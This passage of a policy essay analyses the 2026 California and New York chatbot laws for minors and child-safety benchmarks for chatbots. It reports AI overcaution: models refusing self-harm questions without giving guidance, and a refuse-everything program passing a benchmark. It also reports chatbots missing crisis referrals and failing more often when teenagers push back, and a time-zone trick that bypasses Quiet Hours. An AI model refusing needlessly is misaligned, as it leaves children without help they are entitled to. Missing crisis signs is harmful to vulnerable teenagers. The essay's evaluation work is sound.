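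Age prediction avoids asking most people for documents, but it intrudes on privacy because the company analyses everyone's habits and topics of conversation. Users who object can verify their age with Persona instead, where that option is available, but that also intrudes on their privacy.

American courts have become more willing to allow mandatory age checks under free-speech law. They had blocked most of them since the 1990s, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law on pornographic websites. More than 20 states now have similar laws, most of which apply only if a large share of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A general chatbot has no fixed stock of content to measure, so it is unclear how far the ruling would protect a law that covers chatbots.

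ITIF's alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a child's device once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. App companies would learn almost nothing else about the user, and adults would not have to prove their age. However, the flag would be off until a parent turned it on, so, like ChatGPT's parental alerts, it would not protect minors by default.

### Giving everyone the protected version first

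A company could also start every user in the protected version and let adults ask for the full one. This is closer to how child-resistant bottle caps work, and OpenAI already does it for people who are not logged in.

In the example with 100 million users, suppose 30 percent of adults want the full version. Then 27 million people have to pass a check, six times as many as the age prediction system restricted by mistake. The other 63 million adults get a somewhat more restricted product than they are entitled to, though they may not notice. Minors now have to apply for the adult version, whereas before they only had to escape detection. If 20 percent of minors apply and the check wrongly clears 10 percent of them, 200,000 get through, compared with 1 million before.

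The result depends on how adults unlock the full version. Ticking a box would be a trivial burden for them, but all 2 million minors who applied would get through, twice as many as with age prediction. Requiring a selfie or ID would stop most of those minors, but it would also mean collecting selfies or IDs from 27 million adults who have given no reason to doubt their age.

Some safeguards can stay on for everyone because they take little or nothing away from adults. A crisis hotline is as useful to a suicidal 30-year-old as to a suicidal 15-year-old, so the missed referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute found could be fixed without knowing anyone's age. A company would need an age check only for features that adults may reasonably want and minors should not have, such as erotic roleplay.

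## The California and New York chatbot laws of 2026

Two states now require protections of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October. Under either law, a chatbot company can check its users' ages or give everyone the protected version. California's law prescribes default settings, risk assessments and audits, while New York's bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature and requires no safety testing.

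California named its law Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI.

### How California decides who is a child

As enacted, SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which it defines by what they can do rather than how companies market them (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

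For a chatbot in an app, the operator will mostly rely on an age signal. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup, then send an age bracket to each app. This is close to ITIF's proposed child flag, except that it doesn't depend on a parent knowing about the flag and turning it on. The signal can still be no more accurate than the age entered at setup.

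For a chatbot in a web browser, operators must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft regulations accept facial analysis and government ID but not a user's own statement of age. A teenager may therefore find it easier to give a false age when setting up a phone than when opening the same chatbot on a website. SB 1119 sets no maximum error rate for either age check.

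An operator that prefers not to determine ages must give every user the protections meant for minors. Adults would then have the same time limits as children until the operator actually knew they were adults, so most large companies will probably check ages. A company can also exclude minors, which exempts it from most of the law's other duties, but it must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

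### Defaults that only a parent can change

From 1 July 2027, a child's account must start with these settings:

- no memory of past conversations
- no push notifications
- a limit of one hour for a continuous session
- a limit of two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change the default settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. But in ChatGPT for Teens, Quiet Hours is off until someone sets it, so OpenAI would have to add automatic time limits to comply.

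The memory setting stops the chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones, except for information it needs to keep the child safe or to remember the user's preferences. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may return to a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator may also turn memory on by default for this age group if it has "effective guardrails" to stop memory from weakening its other protections. These could include preventing the chatbot from resuming an earlier conversation about a high-risk topic or limiting the length of conversations.

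The session limit adds little to the daily limit, because the law does not say how long a break must last. A teenager could chat for an hour, stop for a minute and chat for another hour. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager who used three companies' chatbots could spend six hours a day on them.

The law also sets no standard for how hard the limits must be to get around. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that changing a device's time zone bypassed ChatGPT's Quiet Hours. A daily limit with the same flaw might still satisfy an inspector who checked only that it was switched on.

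### Fourteen kinds of output, and crisis referrals

Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of output. A chatbot must not encourage a child to self-harm, use drugs or alcohol, develop disordered eating or hurt others. It must not engage in obscene conversation or depict anyone in sexual material. It also must not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

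The remaining rules cover excessive flattery, attempts to diagnose or treat illness, discouraging breaks or outside help, pressure to spend money on the relationship, improper advertising, and encouraging a child to hide their use or get around parental controls.

A company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally produces one of these outputs, which is realistic because no developer can prevent every bad response. But the law does not set a failure rate above which a company's measures are unreasonable. Courts will probably have to decide what is reasonable, sometimes after a child has been harmed. Children who suffer actual harm from a breach of these rules can sue, as can their parents, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

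The crisis rules address the main weakness that the Institute found in ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol that gives a clear referral to a suicide hotline or similar service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, notify a linked parent (unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm), or do both.

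The text lets an operator offer the crisis line instead of alerting a parent when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, even if the parent has linked an account. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. CalMatters reported a stricter rule, under which operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

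### What California requires companies to test

From July 2027, operators must complete a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its evaluations of each harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

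This should give companies a reason to test before release, but SB 1119 sets no standard that the results must meet. A company could report in its risk assessment that its chatbot missed as many crisis referrals as ChatGPT did in the Institute's tests, and that result would not count as a failure. The company also does not have to publish the assessment, only a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

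By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with "representative samples" of children and parents to make sure they can find and use the safety features. This is the requirement closest to a packaging panel test. Like the adult test for medicine bottles, it measures whether people can use the protection, not whether the protection works. The law does not specify how many people to test, what tasks to give them, how long they get or what share must succeed.

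Operators must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a heavy expense, but it probably also covers many specialist companion apps, whose users may be especially likely to become attached to the chatbot.

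A company also needs an audit before making a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the company a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased, so many important changes could reach children between audits.

### Which audit rules apply

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The first applies only if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, is not in effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the second version should apply.

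The second version omits most of the first version's rules on auditors' independence, along with the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence standards for registered auditors and requires a signed statement that the audit followed its rules. But the deadline for the state to set up the register is 1 January 2029, the same as for the first audits, so an unregistered auditor could apparently carry out an audit in 2028. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but it gives little detail about what independence means.

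The auditor examines whether the company has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. The report must describe the tests of how well the company's protections work, but the law does not require particular results. The public gets a high-level summary, while the attorney general gets a fuller one and can obtain the report itself for cause, with trade secrets redacted.

### No pass mark

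Most of these duties are process requirements, and the rest are design rules, which require a specific product feature. None is a performance standard like the one for medicine bottles.

| Duty in SB 1119 | Type | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Determine users' ages | Process requirement | That it used an accepted method |
| Memory and notifications off | Design rule | That the settings are off by default and only a parent can change them |
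| Time limits | Design rule | That the limits are one and two hours |
| AI notices and usage reminders | Design rule | That they appear and suit the child's age |
| Crisis protocol | Process requirement, with some required features | That it has a protocol with clear referrals |
| Prevent fourteen kinds of output | Process requirement | That its measures were reasonable |
| Risk assessment | Process requirement | That it assessed the risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them |
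| Interface tests | Process requirement | That it tested the interface and recorded its decisions |
| Independent audit | Process requirement | That an auditor reviewed its compliance |

The time limits come closest to a performance standard, since anyone with a test account and a clock could check them. But the 1970 Act does not let the CPSC make this kind of rule. A chatbot company that found a better way to prevent overuse would still have to apply the one-hour and two-hour limits.

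### New York's twelve barred features

The New York text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is much shorter. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, whether or not the system can sustain a relationship. A company may not give a user any of the following features unless it has used an accepted method to check the user's age and does not know that the user is a minor:

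- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions
- implying a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user
- presenting outputs as its own opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier
- deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
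- simulating companionship or deceiving minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help
- putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- sexually explicit content

Businesses' internal tools are exempt, as are chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance that cannot discuss anything else. A general chatbot that helps with homework would not be exempt.

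Until the attorney general's regulations on age checks take effect, operators must check age with a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They can accept a user's unverified claim to be a minor, but not to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. If a permitted check wrongly identifies a 17-year-old as an adult, the operator apparently does not break the law, because it doesn't know the user is a minor.

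The enacted version of the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027 and provides for enforcement only by the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Hoodline (2026) had reported in June that the bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law and would let users sue.

### A ban with no allowance for error

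California requires only reasonable measures, while New York's ban covers any design feature that generates the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. Read literally, New York's law allows no failures, a standard packaging regulators never set for child-resistant bottle caps.

Suppose young New Yorkers receive a million responses a day from one chatbot, and one in 10,000 is flattering enough to break the law. If each of those 100 responses were a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. The law does not specify whether to count responses, users or design features. A company could also argue that an occasional flattering answer is not a "design feature". Much will depend on which cases the attorney general chooses to bring.

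Some of the bans could also make a chatbot less helpful in a crisis. If a teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts one night, the chatbot could not use that information the next, because the New York text has no safety exception like California's. The ban on unprompted emotional questions lets the chatbot respond directly to what the user has just said, but a company might still avoid having it ask later whether the teenager was safe. The attorney general could address both problems by explaining how the office will enforce the rules.

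Hochul's description of the memory rule is broader than the rule itself. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes her as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The law restricts using that information in later conversations but does not expressly forbid keeping it.

### How the two laws compare

| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
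|---|---|---|
| If the company has not checked a user's age | Child protections apply | Barred features are unlawful |
| Can parents relax the rules? | Yes, for the default settings | No |
| Harmful outputs | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds | Ban on 12 kinds of feature |
| Time limits | One hour a session, two hours a day | None |
| Crisis referral | Required | Not in this law |
| Safety testing | Risk assessments, interface tests and audits | None |
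| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Highest civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Main rules start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's approach is stricter as written because companies cannot defend a barred feature by showing that they took reasonable care. California's is more likely to produce useful information, since companies will have to evaluate their chatbots and keep records. In both states, a regulator would have to decide how to measure flattery before trying to prove that a chatbot flattered children too much.

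California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, has been in effect since January 2026. For users an operator knows are minors, it requires notice that the chatbot is AI, a break reminder at least every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. SB 1119 deletes these rules on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July. As written, the law seems to leave a six-month gap. During that time, SB 243's suicide protocol and its general rule against misleading people into thinking they are talking to a human will still apply to users of all ages.

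According to LaCasse, 12 states, including California and New York, had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's new law requires age estimation for every publicly available conversational AI service. Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same methods as California's.

Congress, by contrast, has done little to regulate AI, while President Trump warns states not to act on their own, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. ArcaMax reported in April that the federal government would not challenge states that regulate AI for child safety.

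### The argument over California's law

In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. He feared that it would amount to a total ban, because a company might be unable to show that its chatbot could never do these things. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, and OpenAI then proposed a joint ballot measure but halted it after child-safety and technology groups objected.

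The legislature took up SB 1119 instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses the version of 25 June, which changed considerably before it became law:

| | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before new or substantially modified releases |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
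| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, anonymised | No provision |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No provision |
| Push notifications | Off during set hours | Off at all times |
| Romantic interest and emotional reliance | Not on the list of harmful outputs | On the list |

The first four changes helped companies. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the audits burdensome and ineffective, and the damages excessive. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained about the cost of audits and risk assessments. The final law delays audits for most start-ups but still requires them to do risk assessments.

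The trade groups also objected to vague standards. They said companies could not easily judge what would cause severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. That phrase is still in the law. The draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses became a ban on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is easier to understand but still a matter of opinion. A published test with agreed examples would give companies clearer guidance.

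TechNet, another industry group, argued that one set of time limits could not suit both a companion app and a 17-year-old's study assistant. The objection is fair, particularly for a teenager who cannot get more time because their parents won't link an account. TechNet also complained that nobody had yet measured whether SB 243 was working. But waiting for better evidence would have left children without the new protections, and the legislature could have required companies to collect it while the new rules were in force.

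Some child advocates thought the bill was too weak. An earlier California legislative analysis listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego as an opponent. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if lawmakers added parts of the New York bill. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulated friendship and affection. The final law moves toward such a ban by covering romance, emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship, but it requires only reasonable measures against them.

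The sponsors called the law the most comprehensive of its kind in the country. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Adam Raine's parents say companies released powerful companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections" and call the law a much-needed step forward. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

OpenAI supported it too. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), the company praised the bill's safeguards and said they built on measures it had long backed. It also said the law would preserve young people's access to useful AI tools, according to CalMatters. OpenAI had a commercial interest in preserving that access, since a law that regulates teenagers' use is better for its business than one that bans it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom before the vote, but a person familiar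 with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. OpenAI will still have to change its product to comply with the law, and its support does not show that the law is weak.

### Objections in New York, and free speech

According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Common Sense Media helped to develop the New York bill. The organisation's founder, Jim Steyer, later called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. That may be true of its bans, but he was praising a law his own organisation helped to write.

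The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill would effectively bar minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The final law bans features, so companies can still offer minors a chatbot without those features. But a small company that cannot reliably remove flattery or opinions from its chatbot's answers may find it safer to exclude minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, told Levy that the law's broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

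Both laws also raise free-speech questions. The American Innovators Network warned that California's original sycophancy rule could violate the First Amendment. The Assembly Committee's staff replied that a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own, and that its words may be too far removed from any human decision to count as the company's speech. They cited a Florida case in which a judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed. The case later settled, and the staff acknowledged that no court had ruled authoritatively on the question. Some legal scholars think a chatbot's output could be protected when people have carefully shaped it to express their own views.

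The staff also argued that California's bill mostly covered content that an adult could be liable for saying to a child. This is a good defence of the rules on suicide and sexual material, but a poor one for New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions, because an adult can legally tell a child that her poem is brilliant. The text of the New York law allows a court to strike down one of those bans and leave the rest of the law in force.

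## What a pass-or-fail test of a chatbot would need

Neither California nor New York requires chatbots to reach a measured result. Researchers have built several child-safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts or conversations with a scoring rule. A regulator could set a pass mark for one of these and require every company to meet it, but there is little evidence yet that teenagers are safer using chatbots that score well.

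### The existing benchmarks

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models with 500 prompts and no follow-up messages. In four of its twelve categories, the user is a child who could be harmed by using the chatbot, for example by becoming emotionally dependent on it. In the other eight, someone asks for help harming a child, such as a script for impersonating a trusted adult. The failure rate ranged from 2.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

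The overall failure rate is a poor guide to a teenager's own risk because it combines prompts about harming others with prompts in which the child is the one at risk. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several categories about harming others, but it failed on 26 percent of the prompts in which a child treated it as a therapist.

Three AI models grade each reply from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counts as a failure. The grades agreed with parents' verdicts about as well as two parents agreed with each other (0.55 against 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But pairs of parents disagreed 22 percent of the time, which shows how unsettled the standard is. Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70 percent of the weight and was also one of the models tested, so it could favour its own replies. The weights were chosen to match human verdicts, which makes favouritism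 less likely but does not rule it out.

KIDBench covers children aged 7 to 11. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 questions to 13 models and had another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score the replies from 1 to 5. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When an instruction gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

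They also had an AI model play a child in 100 scenarios, asking five questions in each. Human raters judged 70 percent of a sample of its messages clearly childlike, 26 percent slightly off and 4 percent not childlike. A child psychologist and a second reviewer trained in psychology approved the scenarios and scoring criteria, but nobody directly compared DeepSeek's scores with experts'.

ChildSafe simulates four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) ran five-turn conversations with four models, which scored between 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1. The average was 0.797 with 9-to-11-year-olds and about 10 percent lower, at 0.715, with the youngest group. The paper gives the difference as 11.5 percent, apparently because it divides by the lower score.

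The simulated children's sentence length, vocabulary and grammar were statistically similar to those in CHILDES, a database of real children's speech. Murali and colleagues say this makes the simulations plausible, but not faithful copies of real children. Even "plausible" may be too generous, because in one sample transcript the simulated 15-to-17-year-old replies to a request for help with fractions by saying "im happy to assist", as a chatbot would. The judge was GPT-4o, and the paper reports no comparison of its scores with those of experts.

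The most useful benchmark for teenagers is a newer one, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. The failure rate was 43.3 percent by default and 24.9 percent when an instruction identified the user as a teenager and set out safety rules. With that instruction, the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 7.5 to 43.6 percent. The scoring was strict, because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it for that scenario.

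The AI judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of 612 decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. On 58 decisions about the quality of a reply, agreement was only 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Whether simulated teenagers resemble real ones

Four clinicians helped Mock and colleagues choose the model that played the teenagers. They rated its conversations "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians know how teenagers talk to clinicians, which may differ from how they type to a chatbot. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a mental-health benchmark, notes that it is unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with. Therapy transcripts are a poor comparison because people are usually more direct with chatbots.

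*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that simulated users are too easy to deal with. It compared 1,000 real conversations with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompt-based simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more praise and volunteered more about themselves. A chatbot that does well with these users may do worse with a teenager who gives short, vague answers and changes the subject.

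These were general users working on everyday tasks, so the result may not apply to teenagers in distress. Clinicians can also write scenarios that are harder than ordinary conversations, which would make a chatbot look worse than it usually is. To find out, researchers would need to compare the simulated conversations with teenagers' real conversations, most of which are held by the companies.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT for Teens, has begun working on these problems with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Torney writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that the partners will study which test methods work and build the missing ones. They want to know how well a stand-in represents a real teenager and whether a judge's idea of harm matches what harms children. They have not yet announced any results.

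Torney also questions whether benchmarks test the right thing. Most send prompts directly to the underlying model, bypassing the age checks, parental controls and crisis features of the product that teenagers use. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a test of 11 finished apps, with an AI model playing the child. Of the 1,144 conversations, 47 percent failed. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, so checking only the settings would have missed much of the problem.

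### What happens in longer conversations

A chatbot can answer a single question well and still fail later in the conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often gave suitable replies to clear, one-off statements about mental health, but missed warning signs and got distracted in longer conversations. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

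*SaplingGuard* (2026) measured the decline across nine models. The share of harmful replies to simulated adolescents rose from 9.65 percent in the first turn to 19.84 percent in the second and 23.23 percent in the third. The dialogues also became riskier as they went on, so the increase does not show that length alone weakens the safeguards. When the researchers added a separate safety system, the rate stayed between about 4 and 6 percent.

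In KIDBench, some models' scores fell over five turns, mainly because the models gave more stock refusals and less emotional support, not because they gave out more harmful content. The stronger models' scores were fairly stable.

The teenager's reactions matter as well as the length of the conversation. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued one copy with a teenager who accepted the limit and another with a teenager who pushed back. Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness and 11.9 points on helping with substance misuse. With the teen instruction, the increases were 9.9 and 4.0 points. Because the earlier messages were identical, this is much stronger evidence of cause than comparing short and long chats.

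A test therefore needs long conversations in which some of the teenagers resist. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) recommends recording how many exchanges pass before the first failure. This count would distinguish a chatbot that fails immediately from one that fails after an hour, which matters if the law limits sessions to an hour.

### A possible test for missed crisis referrals

The packaging test measures only whether people can open the package. A chatbot can fail in dozens of ways, and a single score could mask a serious failure if the chatbot did well at other tasks, such as homework help. A regulator would do better to start with one harm that is relatively easy to check. Missed crisis referrals are a good candidate because a tester can see whether a reply names a hotline.

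The chatbot test in this table is hypothetical:

| Choice | Packaging test | Possible chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Small children, then older adults | Adult testers playing teenagers, on accounts set to ages 13 to 17 |
| Task | Open the package | Disclose a crisis, openly or through hints |
| Length | Ten minutes | Mostly 20 exchanges, with some chats of 150 |
| Failure | The package opens | No hotline or professional help within two replies of the disclosure |
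| Pass mark | At most 20 percent of children succeed | A failure rate below 5 percent at first, and later below 1 percent |
| Check on usefulness | 90 percent of adults can open and close it | 90 percent of harmless requests get a useful answer |

Adult testers could use the finished product, as the Institute's testers do. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search features this way, making more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children of 11 and 15. The features failed all five of its pass-or-fail criteria, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Simulated teenagers are cheaper and more consistent, so they could cover more situations, but the pass-or-fail result should depend on tests of the finished product. As with packaging, the rules would need to fix the mix of participants, because a company could otherwise test mostly with polite 17-year-olds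 who state their problem clearly.

Defining failure is the hard part. Everyone in the room can see when a cap comes off. A missing hotline is almost as clear, but it takes judgement to decide whether a hint was strong enough to require one. Clinicians would have to decide this for each scenario in advance and drop any they could not agree on. That would make the verdicts more consistent, but it would also remove some of the ambiguous cases in which chatbots do worst. In Mock and colleagues' conversations, chatbots failed to respond adequately to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time, even with the teen instruction.

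An AI judge could screen the conversations, but it could not give the final verdict on rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 3 of 3,000 conversations and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. The judge would flag about 30 good conversations along with the three bad ones, so people would need to review every flagged conversation. They would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones, because missed failures would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

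### The statistics of rare failures

If testers hold 3,000 independent conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate *p* could still be about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in every million conversations. This figure comes from solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 5 percent, the same calculation as for ChatGPT's missing parental alerts. In general, with no failures in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

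In a test of how a chatbot responds to crises, the sample size that matters is the number of crisis conversations, which is easy to confuse with the total number reviewed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found no case in which Ash should have given crisis resources but did not, which puts the upper limit on such failures at 0.5 percent of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. Ash gave resources in all six, which is still compatible with its missing up to 39 percent of such cases, and this is the figure relevant to a teenager in crisis.

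KORA's app scores have a similar limit because, according to its method, each app had only four conversations on each risk. Passing all four would be compatible with a failure rate of 53 percent. The scores are therefore more informative about an app as a whole than about any one risk.

Repeated conversations about the same situation also count for less than they seem to. If testers ran 100 scenarios 30 times each, they would have 3,000 conversations but only 100 situations. With a correlation of 0.3 between repeats of the same scenario, the usual correction is

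3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 309.

The test would then provide about as much information as 309 independent conversations, and a result with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 percent, instead of 0.1 percent.

Small failure rates add up for someone who uses a chatbot every day. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But failures may not be independent. If a chatbot always fails with 1 percent of teenagers and never with the rest, the average rate is the same, but only 1 percent of teenagers ever experience a failure. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to put the same persona through many conversations.

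### Why a cap can fail more often than a chatbot

A 20 percent opening rate is tolerable for a cap partly because few toddlers spend long trying to open a bottle, and a parent may notice those who do. The rate is also a share of children, not of attempts, and many children who cannot open a cap one day will still be unable to open it the next.

A teenager may talk to a chatbot several times a day with nobody watching. If 100,000 teenagers each had one crisis conversation with a chatbot every week, and the chatbot failed in 20 percent of those conversations, 20,000 teenagers would get a bad response each week. The 100,000 figure is invented, but it is plausible for a chatbot with 100 million teenage users.

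A 20 percent failure rate would be less worrying for a mild harm, such as overpraising a poem. The pass mark should therefore depend on how serious the harm is, much as the rules for blister packs depend on how toxic each tablet is.

The pass mark also has to be achievable. The 1970 Act allows only standards that are technically feasible, and most chatbots today would probably fail a 1 percent limit on missed referrals. ChatGPT missed 26 percent in the Institute's test, where the standard allows 5 percent. Starting at 5 percent and tightening the limit later would put pressure on companies without banning every product at once.

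Requiring no failures at all sounds strict, but it makes a test depend heavily on luck. These are the chances of passing under two possible rules:

| True failure rate | No failures in 300 conversations | At most 3 failures in 775 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Both rules have a 95 percent chance of rejecting a chatbot that fails in 1 percent of conversations. But the shorter test also rejects almost half of the chatbots that fail in only 0.2 percent. The longer test is fairer to good products and gives companies less reason to keep retesting until they pass by luck. For a 5 percent limit, allowing up to three failures in 153 conversations would be about as strict.

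### Checking that people can still use it

A bottle with its cap glued on would pass the child panel and fail the adult one. Most chatbot benchmarks have no equivalent of the adult panel. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a program that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", and it passed 99.9 percent of the time. Their benchmark doesn't measure excessive refusal because they expect developers' other tests to penalise it. *MinorBench*, an early benchmark, likewise measured whether models refused unsuitable questions from children.

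Refusing too much can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. When KIDBench's questions gave no sign of the user's age, 83.8 percent of replies about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance. Such a refusal can leave a child without help, even if it looks cautious. Excessive refusals also keep teenagers from ordinary uses of the product. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

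One remedy is to add a second set of requests that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as a question about suicide in *Hamlet* or about how opioids affect the brain. Testers would send them from both teen and adult accounts, and the chatbot would have to pass this part as well as the safety part. The test should also include adults on teen accounts, since age checks will put some there by mistake.

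People disagree about what is harmless, which weakens the test. Some parents would object to a frank answer about contraception that others would want their child to have. A regulator could leave out the most disputed questions, but companies might then block those topics without losing marks.

A chatbot may be able to become safer without becoming much less useful. The CPSC found several caps that were easy for older people to open and very hard for children, and the teen instruction reduced failures for all 18 chatbots in the study by Mock and colleagues. But that study used only risky scenarios, so it cannot show whether the instruction made the chatbots worse at helping with homework.

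### What real children and parents could test

In a packaging panel, a child who succeeds has only opened a harmless test package. In a chatbot test with real children, a failure would harm the child, who would have to read something like encouragement to self-harm for the failure to be recorded. Parental consent would not make that acceptable. Testing crisis referrals would be even harder to justify, because testers would have to either recruit suicidal teenagers and wait to see whether the chatbot referred them to help, or ask healthy teenagers to act out a crisis.

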